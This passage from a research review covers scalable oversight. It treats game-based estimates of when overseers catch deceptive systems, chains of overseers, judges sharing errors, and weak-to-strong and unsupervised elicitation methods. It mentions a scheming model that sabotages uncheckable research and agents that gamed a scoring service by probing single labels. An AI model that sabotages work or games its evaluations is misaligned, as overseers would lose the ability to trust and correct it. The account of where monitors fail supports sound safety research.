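The general gap *D* therefore matters only to the extent that the system can turn general ability into skill at this game. Suppose the gap is 400 points and the overseer is at *x* = 0 with a starting advantage of 100. If the system's slope is 0, the overseer wins 64 percent of the time, as it would at any gap. If the slope is 1, the overseer wins 15 percent of the time, and if it is 2, about 2 percent.

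The last term of the equation describes what happens when both sides improve together. Suppose the overseer's slope is 1 and both sides gain 200 points of general ability, so the general gap stays at 400 points. The overseer's chance rises from 64 to 85 percent if the system's slope is 0, stays at 15 percent if it is 1, and falls below 1 percent if it is 2.

The four games show both effects. In Debate and Wargames, overseers gain from general ability and systems gain little or nothing, but the estimated success rates in the two games are very different, which suggests that Wargames heavily favours the system from the start. In Backdoor Code, overseers start ahead, but systems gain more from general ability, which erodes the overseers' lead. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for games in which overseers both start ahead and gain more from general ability than systems do.

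How quickly performance changes with general ability can depend on the questions as well as the rules. In debate, judges improved with general ability on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, which used yes-or-no questions, neither judges nor debaters changed much.

### Chains of overseers

If one overseer can't handle a much stronger system, a chain of overseers might. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Recursive reward modelling relies on a similar chain. The earlier toy calculation for it left out errors, which Engels and colleagues include.

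Suppose both slopes are 1 and the chain has *n* equal steps. Each overseer is then *D*/*n* points of general ability below the system it oversees, and every step has to succeed, so

P(chain succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ.

Here *D* is the capability gap. *A* corresponds to the generator–verifier gap because it measures how much easier the overseer's job is than the system's when the two are equally capable.

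| Steps | Gap 400, no advantage | Gap 400, advantage 300 | Gap 1,000, advantage 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% | 2% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% | 11% |
| 8 | under 1% | 18% | 8% |

With no advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps raises the chance of success at each step from 9 to 24 percent, but both steps have to succeed, which happens only 6 percent of the time. With a 300-point advantage, each of two steps succeeds 64 percent of the time, and the chain succeeds 41 percent of the time. Using four steps instead raises the success rate of each step to 76 percent but lowers that of the chain to 33 percent.

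Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer but add more contests that it could lose. An overseer with a 300-point advantage loses 15 percent of the time even against an equally able system, so each extra step brings at least a 15 percent chance of losing. An overseer with no advantage loses half the time against an equal, so splitting the gap into smaller steps cannot help. For a 400-point gap, two steps are better than one only if the advantage is more than about 174 points. Even when the advantage is extremely large, the best number of steps is limited, at about nine for a 1,500-point gap.

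The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps, so even the best chains don't make oversight reliable in Mafia, Backdoor Code or Wargames. Engels and colleagues report that success falls quickly towards zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. A mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail, or a later overseer could catch it. The formula covers only one chain, and developers would need another chain for each much stronger system. If every chain succeeded 90 percent of the time and any failure was permanent, the chance of no failure would fall below half by the seventh chain.

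### Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch

The players in these games are told to deceive or to detect deception. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that ordinary mistakes also become harder to catch as the generator improves. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

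On mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17 percent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. That drop is equivalent to the generator gaining about 400 Elo points. Verifiers mostly kept accepting correct solutions, so the extra errors were wrong solutions that they accepted.

In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators contradicted themselves, which gave the verifier errors it could detect. A strong generator might omit a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake to a wrong answer. To catch the mistake, the verifier has to identify the missing case.

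A stronger verifier helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the generator was strong, using GPT-4o to filter out wrong solutions helped little more than using a 7-billion-parameter model, because neither caught many of the errors. A stronger verifier therefore helps least with strong generators and very hard problems, which are the cases that oversight schemes are meant for.

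An error's apparent subtlety is a poor guide to whether judges will catch it. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on flawed answers that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same questions. GPT-4o rated the two sets about equally subtle, but every judge did worse on Claude's, by an average of 17.8 points, though the ranking of the judges stayed largely the same. Developers can therefore use judges' accuracy on one generator's mistakes to help choose between them, but not to predict how many of another generator's mistakes a judge will miss.

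### A different judge or a stronger one?

A judge doesn't always need to be stronger than the generator. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a stronger checker helped on trivia questions but not on a multiple-choice exam. The paper measures the probability a checker gives to the words in another model's answer, where a low probability suggests an error. It scores this signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower probability than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50 percent for a useless signal.

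On the MMLU exam, the best result came from two models of the same size but from different families. Qwen-7B's surprise ranked OLMo-7B's answers correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when Qwen-7B checked Qwen-0.5B, a much smaller model from its own family. Models from different families apparently make different confident mistakes, so one can detect the other's mistakes without being better overall.

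On the TriviaQA trivia questions, surprise ranked answers correctly an average of 78 percent of the time for pairs of models with a large difference in accuracy, and 59 percent for pairs with a small one. Two models of similar size may lack the same facts. For one pair whose accuracy differed by one percentage point, the figure was 42 percent, which is worse than guessing.

This is encouraging for supervising systems with equally able ones. It is much weaker evidence about overseers that are less able than the system, because every checker in the study was at least as accurate as the generator it checked.

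### When the judge makes the same mistakes

The benefit of a different judge depends on its errors staying different. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether they do. Two accurate models agree most of the time just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

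Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on 82 percent and their similarity is 0. If instead they are both wrong on 5 percent, they agree on 90 percent, and their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44. For questions with more options, the full measure also takes into account whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

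Across 130 models, similarity rose with ability, even between models from different developers. Judges also favoured models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for accuracy. They have not shown that similarity causes the preference, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities.

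In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show how shared errors can distort oversight. They used a judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge approved wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers that differed from them. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Training a stronger system on such verdicts would reward it for copying the judge's mistakes.

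Judges that reason about an answer can do better than this, but they may still be weakest on tasks they cannot do well themselves. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model judged answers 15.5 points less accurately on requests where it could not improve its own answer without help.

Recent models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each picked the better response 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence is roughly

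*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4,

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the correlation. All three made the same error together nearly eight times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Adding weaker judges can provide more independent evidence. Six frontier judges counted as 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a separate set of safety questions, where the frontier judges were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3 percent right against 68 percent. Using a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper, specialised judge.

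### What the games can say about systems beyond human ability

Oversight games are useful for comparing designs. A rule change that raises overseers' ratings without changing systems' ratings is worth trying with stronger models. The games can also help identify weak designs early, because a scheme that fails when the system is only slightly stronger than its overseer is unlikely to work at a wider gap.

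The percentages are much harder to apply to systems beyond human ability, because the general ratings come from people voting on answers. Once people can no longer tell which of two answers is better, their votes can't be used to measure whether a system is 400 or 1,000 points above its overseer.

No people acted as overseers either. Human ability is roughly fixed, so a steep slope for overseers helps only if the overseers are AI models or people with AI assistance. In a chain, people might supervise the first model directly, but every later step would depend on models they trusted because earlier steps seemed to succeed. The games also have identifiable winners, unlike open-ended work such as a ten-year strategy, although in Wargames another language model decides who wins.

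The systems in the games were also instructed to deceive and were not trained against their overseers. A system trained against a particular overseer, as in the experiments on preference feedback and debate, could have a much steeper slope than those measured.

A trend can also break when a new kind of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge could estimate a model's ability by comparing its solutions to easy problems with those of earlier models. The estimates did not get worse as new models pulled further ahead of the earlier ones. But the judge greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 6.20 for those models and 0.24 for other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning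 from the judge removed only about half of the error.

That study measured ability, not error detection, but researchers could test oversight curves the same way, by fitting them to older models and checking the predictions against newer ones. Engels and colleagues based their curves on models from early 2025 and earlier, so many stronger models are now available for this test.

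## Which frontier tasks may be as hard to judge as to do?

Most oversight experiments use problems with known answers, but much of the work people want to delegate to advanced AI has no known answers. Judging may have an advantage over doing the task because it takes fewer resources, is more accurate or is more robust. Work without known answers can be hard to judge for several reasons, and each removes a different part of that advantage.

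### What makes work hard to judge

Some tasks have no accessible ground truth. Suppose one AI system forecasts a 10 percent chance that AI models will be scheming against their developers in five years, and another forecasts 30 percent. A judge can check the sources and arithmetic behind each number, but has to make a forecast to choose between them. The verdict is then unlikely to be more accurate than the judge's own attempt at the task.

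Waiting for the outcome gives only weak evidence about which forecast was better. If one forecast puts the chance of scheming at 10 percent and another at 30 percent, and no scheming appears, the result favours the lower forecast by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Even if 10 percent is correct, it would take about 26 separate questions like this one, on average, before the results favoured it by 20 to 1. With strategies, people also see only the results of the one they chose, so a company can prosper for ten years without learning that another plan would have done better.

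Other tasks require a claim about all cases, such as "this system is safe". A reviewer might have to certify, for example, that a coding agent will never insert a backdoor. No number of clean programs proves this. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean programs are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.03 percent, or 300 backdoors per million programs. Testing for very rare failures takes far more work than asserting that there are none. The verdict is also not robust, because the agent may behave differently on inputs an attacker chooses or when it recognises a test.

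Some tasks are hard to judge because their results take so long to arrive. A plan for launching a company in a new country will eventually make money or lose it, so a judge who waits can be fairly accurate. But the judge needs years, while an AI system might write the plan in minutes. Carlsmith points out that developers would also struggle to train on such results, because they are few and slow to arrive. Other results arrive only once. For example, if a plan for containing a dangerous system fails, there may be no second attempt.

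A task can also be hard to judge because people disagree about what makes an answer correct. Suppose an AI system proposes a definition of manipulation, so that developers can train models not to manipulate people. Two philosophers might agree about everything the definition implies and still disagree about whether it is right. It is then unclear what an accurate verdict would be, and a judge's approval may show only that the system has learned the judge's opinions.

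Finally, AI can produce too much work for people to read. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented far more training methods than people could have checked by rerunning them. If agents produce 150 methods in two days and a person needs an hour to review each, the review takes nearly four working weeks. The reviewer could still judge any one method accurately, but checking would no longer be faster than generating. Accuracy may also fall if the reviewer starts to hurry.

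One task can combine several of these difficulties. Deciding whether to train a more powerful model might involve a forecast, a claim about all cases and thousands of pages of evidence, with only one chance to get it right.

### Work checked by experiment and work checked by thinking

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people evaluate it, whereas the earlier argument over whether people can recognise good research of this kind treated it mostly as one kind of work. The easiest kind to evaluate is work meant to raise a number, such as a model's score for honesty. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But they can test an interpretation by its predictions and check any mathematics. Fields tend to struggle where such checks are scarce. Economists often cannot run controlled experiments,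 for instance, and physicists find it hard to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work in which people can only think and argue about a claim and never get to see the answer. The main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. People have made progress in these fields, but they disagree much more widely and persistently than in the empirical sciences, so Carlsmith trusts human judgment less in conceptual research.

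Alignment research includes all of these. Developers can measure how often a model flatters its users and run experiments on what causes the flattery. Overall strategies, accounts of how AI might cause a disaster and arguments that a particular system is safe are largely conceptual. Carlsmith also counts the original proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual, because nobody could test them properly at the time. Researchers have since run many experiments on them, so work can become easier to judge as models improve.

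Carlsmith's goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build one without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing more of the empirical work they already do. He assumes that getting from there to safe superintelligence will also require conceptual work, and that AI will have to do much of it.

He hopes that AI can first do an enormous amount of empirical research, and that people can use the results to judge the conceptual work. Some of that research would help people evaluate finished work, for example by testing many versions of debate and task-splitting, including versions nobody has thought of yet. The rest would help them evaluate the process that produced the work. Researchers could study what happens inside a model, or how habits it learned on tasks people can judge carry over to tasks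 they can't. If they understood this well enough, they might have good reason to trust an argument they could not assess directly.

He takes some comfort in other fields having similar problems. Companies that want AI to cure cancer or design products also need to evaluate its work, so they have a commercial reason to develop better methods. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment, and the methods may arrive too late if AI progress accelerates before anyone has automated the other sciences.

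How hard work is to judge also depends on how good it needs to be. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it. String theorists might be just as unable to evaluate superhuman research in their field. Judging work at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier, and his plan needs only that at first.

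### Does success on checkable work carry over?

The plan depends on both the AI's performance and the success of the oversight methods carrying over to conceptual work. The AI's performance may have depended on feedback that conceptual work cannot provide. As an oversight method, debate may help a judge with mathematics because a faulty step is easy to recognize once someone has found it, but in a dispute about the nature of agency, the two sides may not agree on what counts as a fault.

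Developers can partly test whether training in some fields carries over to others. For example, they could train a model on mathematics and programming and then test it on biology. But this only works in fields where they can score the results, so even many successes would not show whether the model does as well where nobody can score it. Carlsmith accepts that experiments on oversight are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where experts agree less about which work is good, and he leaves open how far the methods will go.

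Scheming would make the evidence even less reliable. A scheming model could do excellent alignment research where people can check it and sabotage the research they can't check. Carlsmith therefore regards methods for detecting and preventing scheming as especially important to the plan.

The objection leaves open whether success will carry over, but it shows that people would have to rely on an explanation of why it should, and that explanation is partly conceptual work.

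### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) offers evidence on how well people and models judge research before anyone has carried it out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, starting mostly from questions behind real proposals by professional researchers. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

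Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, hardly more often than two coins would. They may still have known something. Suppose that one proposal really is better, that each researcher picks it with probability *a*, and that their errors are independent. Then

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²,

and 53 percent agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 62 percent. If the researchers shared some misconceptions, their accuracy could be lower.

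To get more reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion matched these labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. None of the other models did clearly better than chance.

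One cause of the models' errors seems fixable. They tended to favour the proposal that answered the original question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. The researchers could discuss the proposals before settling on a score, while each model worked alone. More importantly, nobody carried out the experiments, so the labels record which proposals the researchers preferred, not which would have succeeded. A model with better judgment than the researchers would score poorly wherever it disagreed with them.

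### Research that a benchmark can score

In the same month, AI did very well at another kind of safety research. Chen and colleagues asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

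1. The agent reads earlier results and proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any result.
3. Another model checks the code for cheating and compares it with the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

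(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

Raising a score from 60 to 80 percent, for example, is half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that did not improve one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods the agents chose for further testing still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

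For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

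Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

These results are compatible with the poor scores on TASTE because the agents did not need to know in advance which method was best. Suppose that only 2 percent of an agent's ideas work and that it cannot tell which. If it can try just one, its chance of success is 2 percent. If it can try 150 and a reliable benchmark identifies the ones that work, its chance of finding at least one is

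1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

On the benchmark, a model with poor judgment uses more computing time. On TASTE, the model has to choose without running anything. It also has to decide which questions are worth asking, whereas Chen and colleagues had already chosen the failures and how to measure them. They suggest dividing the work in a similar way in future, with people choosing or building the benchmarks and AI searching for methods that do well on them.

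Tests in other fields show a similar difference between designing research and choosing what to study. *TasteVal* (2026) compares how well AI systems and experts direct experiments on set problems, using the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that, by November, broader analyses of this "experimental research taste" had put AI above a human expert baseline. In their own test, the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

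### Substitutes for the missing answers

Researchers who study this kind of judgment have no ground truth, so they have to use a measurable proxy. *TastyBench* used the speed at which papers collect citations. Models predicted this badly, but *TastyBench* also says that citation speed is probably a flawed measure of quality.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same topics and methods but rarely contained the same concrete plans. Matching later papers is an imperfect measure of quality because the field may have overlooked a good idea, so experts also reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated proposals that resembled no human paper lowest, which suggests that most of these were weak rather than overlooked.

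The experts also found that the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected chance of success. This combination is bad for oversight because a hurried judge sees presentation first.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, came closer to ground truth by having an AI system attempt every experiment that other AI agents had proposed, including the ones they ranked last. Three models then audited the results and judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke could not show that choosing it was better than choosing the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents could therefore produce worthwhile ideas, but it is unclear how well they could tell which ones to pursue. The test still relied on models to decide which experiments were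 valuable, and their judgments may also be unreliable.

### When the answer key is wrong

Checking an answer can become harder than producing it, even when the question has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra and colleagues, consists of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the main result, that GPT-6 Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right for an average of less than three dollars per problem. Several of its answers were at first counted as wrong but turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

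A grader who had trusted those solutions would have marked correct work as wrong. The alternative is to work through the physics again. One of the problems asks for a single number that describes a quantum system at a critical point, which is hard to check without another derivation or a numerical calculation. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, eight hours of expert time costs $1,200, at least 400 times as much as the model's answer.

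This doesn't show that experts are generally worse judges than AI in physics. The problems were well defined, and somebody eventually established which answers were right. But judges are usually measured by comparing their verdicts with an answer key, and that stops working once the people who write the key make more mistakes than the system they are testing.

### Hard in principle, or only for lack of tools?

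Of the things that make frontier tasks hard to judge, size seems most like a problem that better tools could solve. The experiments on splitting tasks suggest that AI can already help with long documents and long lists of criteria. They give less reason to think it can help find flaws that show up only when someone considers the whole work.

Claims about all cases are hard to judge in principle if they concern every possible program. No procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, and the proof extends to deciding whether a program will ever misbehave. This theorem is firm, but it implies little about any one system, because developers choose what they build and may be able to build some systems in a form that people can check. The limit on what testing alone can establish is equally firm and matters more in practice, because current AI models do not come with proofs of safety.

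Tools can partly make up for late results, because early measurements can sometimes stand in for a distant outcome. For example, researchers might track tumour size in a medical trial before survival data are available. But no tool can repeat an outcome that happens only once. The same is true of long-range forecasts, although a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions gives some reason to trust their longer-range ones. Trusting forecasts decades ahead on this basis assumes that the record carries over, and there is little evidence for or against that.

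Conceptual work is the most uncertain case. The main evidence that it is hard to judge is its long history of disagreement, which could reflect a lack of right answers or slow progress towards them. The discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded suggest that disagreement has several causes, at least for safety proposals. About 37 percent of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or not knowing earlier research, all of which better tools could reduce. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle some of those. Only 21 percent came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. But these were proposals for experiments, which are much easier to judge than philosophy, and only ten people took part.

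## What can oversight rest on when judging is no easier than doing?

If judging work is as hard as producing it, an overseer who could not have done the work needs some other source of information about its quality. Researchers have tried using what a strong model knows, people's judgments of easier work, agreement among the model's answers, and the model's internal workings. Each approach replaces the assumption that judging is easy with a different assumption, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

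### What the strong model already knows

Weak-to-strong generalisation assumes that a capable model has already learned the difference between good and bad work. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some ability to tell whether the code does what the user asked. Labels from a weaker supervisor then only have to indicate which parts of what it has learned the model should use.

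Nobody can yet test this with people and vastly superhuman systems, so the researchers put a small model in the place of the people:

1. They train a small model on true answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
3. They train a much larger model, the student, on these labels.
4. They train another copy of the large model on the true answers, to see how well it could have done.

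They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true answers − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and the copy trained on true answers 90 percent. The student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied every mistake would score 0. (The 45 percent that debate training recovered on mathematics problems is a measure of the same kind.)

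In the original 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at roughly the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was only a little weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak. Students did worst at predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, usually recovering about 10 percent. Reward models do this task, so the result is a bad sign for ordinary preference feedback on very capable systems.

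Burns and colleagues improved results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. When supervisor and student were close in size, the change had little effect or made results worse.

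### Which mistakes does the student copy?

A student can easily learn a supervisor's consistent error, such as always approving answers with long reference lists, but scattered mistakes give it no pattern to copy. In the 2023 experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training examples, because they began to fit the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the true answers to find that moment.

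Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the point precisely for a simple kind of student, one that can learn only certain patterns. They divide the supervisor's average squared error into a part that fits those patterns, which the student inherits, and a part that doesn't, which the student filters out. If *A* is the error the student would have even with true labels, then

student's error = *A* + inherited error,

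improvement over the supervisor = filtered error − *A*.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 5 and *A* is 1. If the student filters out 4 of the 5, its own error is 2. If it filters out nothing, its error is 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it is a good teacher for this student. The mathematics covers linear learners, not the full retraining of a language model, but it suggests a worry about human supervisors. A large language model can represent people's systematic errors, such as trusting confident prose, very well, so it may learn them instead of filtering them out.

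Students can also do worse than their supervisors when the training examples differ from the ones that matter. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happened with the basic method. Its remedy is to use several weak supervisors and learn during training how much weight to give each. Other follow-ups try to identify reliable labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises finding out whether the strong model can already answer the question, and *Trust Functions* (2026) is about learning when to trust the supervisor.

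AI agents have since found methods that work much better than existing ones, at least on a small scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming. Another failed on programming, apparently because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer there. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

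The 97 percent also depended on help that a real overseer would lack. The agents' methods did not train on the true answers, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against those answers. Some agents exploited this by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

### Reliable judgments of easier work

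Weak-to-strong generalisation uses unreliable labels on hard tasks, while easy-to-hard generalisation uses reliable labels on easy tasks only. The latter assumes that what makes work good stays much the same as the work gets harder.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained a judge on levels 1 to 3 to assess both the steps and the final answer. They gave it no answers for problems at levels 4 and 5, then had it score solutions to them. They used the scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem and to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

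The larger model solved 52.5 percent of 500 test problems from all five difficulty levels when the judge helped choose among 1,024 solutions per problem. With a simple majority vote, the same model solved at most 46.4 percent, even after training on worked solutions from every level, though the vote used only 256 solutions per problem. Reinforcement learning with the judge could also beat training on the answers to all the problems, including the hard ones.

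This approach still partly depends on a generator–verifier gap. Sun and colleagues expected the judge to carry over to harder problems better than the generator would because they think evaluation is easier than generation. Under their approach, the trained judge has to assess hard work so that a person doesn't have to. It probably helped that hard mathematics problems involve much the same kinds of steps as easy ones. A ten-year strategy differs in kind from a one-week plan because it depends on how competitors respond and on events that never come up within a week.

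Later evidence is mixed and concerns models that produce answers rather than judge them. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that training on one level carried over much less well to another as the distance between them grew. In the planning tasks of *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy cases still helped with hard ones under every method except plain fine-tuning. These results support short steps up in difficulty more than long ones.

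Ansh suggests giving a model strong feedback in a field that is as hard as alignment research but much easier to check, and hoping that its good work carries over. Some fields may fit this description, perhaps because people have worked on them for longer, and Ansh's example is secure cryptographic protocols. Ansh finds this plausible because making advanced AI safe looks more like another branch of computer science than like population ethics. The resemblance to computer science is much weaker for the conceptual parts of the work, where people most need help.

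### Agreement among the model's own answers

Unsupervised elicitation uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that fit together, on the assumption that true answers fit together better than any others the model could give.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their version internal coherence maximisation. The model has to label many claims true or false, and each complete set of labels receives the score

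*U* = *α* × Σ log P(each label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where *α* sets the balance between the two terms. The probabilities come from the pretrained model itself, and they are high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model recognises. The penalty for contradictions rules out trivial solutions, such as calling everything true. For example, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" cannot both be true.

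Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, by changing old labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
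5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

The table compares the resulting accuracy with the accuracy from training on external labels. The last column gives the accuracy of an older unsupervised method, which searches the model's internal activity for a pattern that takes opposite values for contradictory statements.

| Task | Outside labels | The model's own labels | Older method |
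|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% (true labels) | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% (true labels) | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The method also worked for guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, a task people do badly. People were right 60 percent of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right about 80 percent of the time, matching its accuracy when trained on true labels. Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained without human labels. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from one of Anthropic's existing reward models,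 so they measure agreement with that model rather than correctness.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. A coherent set of answers is one that the pretrained model can describe briefly, and short descriptions are less likely to fit a task by accident. The strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the pretrained model represents the world.

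### When the most coherent answer is false

Rules other than truth can also label claims consistently, such as "what most people believe" or "what a left-wing reader would accept". If the model recognises one of these rules more easily than it recognises truth, the search will settle on that rule instead of truth.

More examples make this worse. Suppose that under the true labels the model predicts each label from the others with a probability of 0.90, and that under the popular-belief labels the figure is 0.92. Over 1,000 claims, the popular-belief labels come out more likely by a factor of

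(0.92 / 0.90)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion.

In an extreme case, Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun. The model had no way of guessing this preference, and its labels were no better than chance. The same would happen with any value that people hold but the model doesn't associate with the task.

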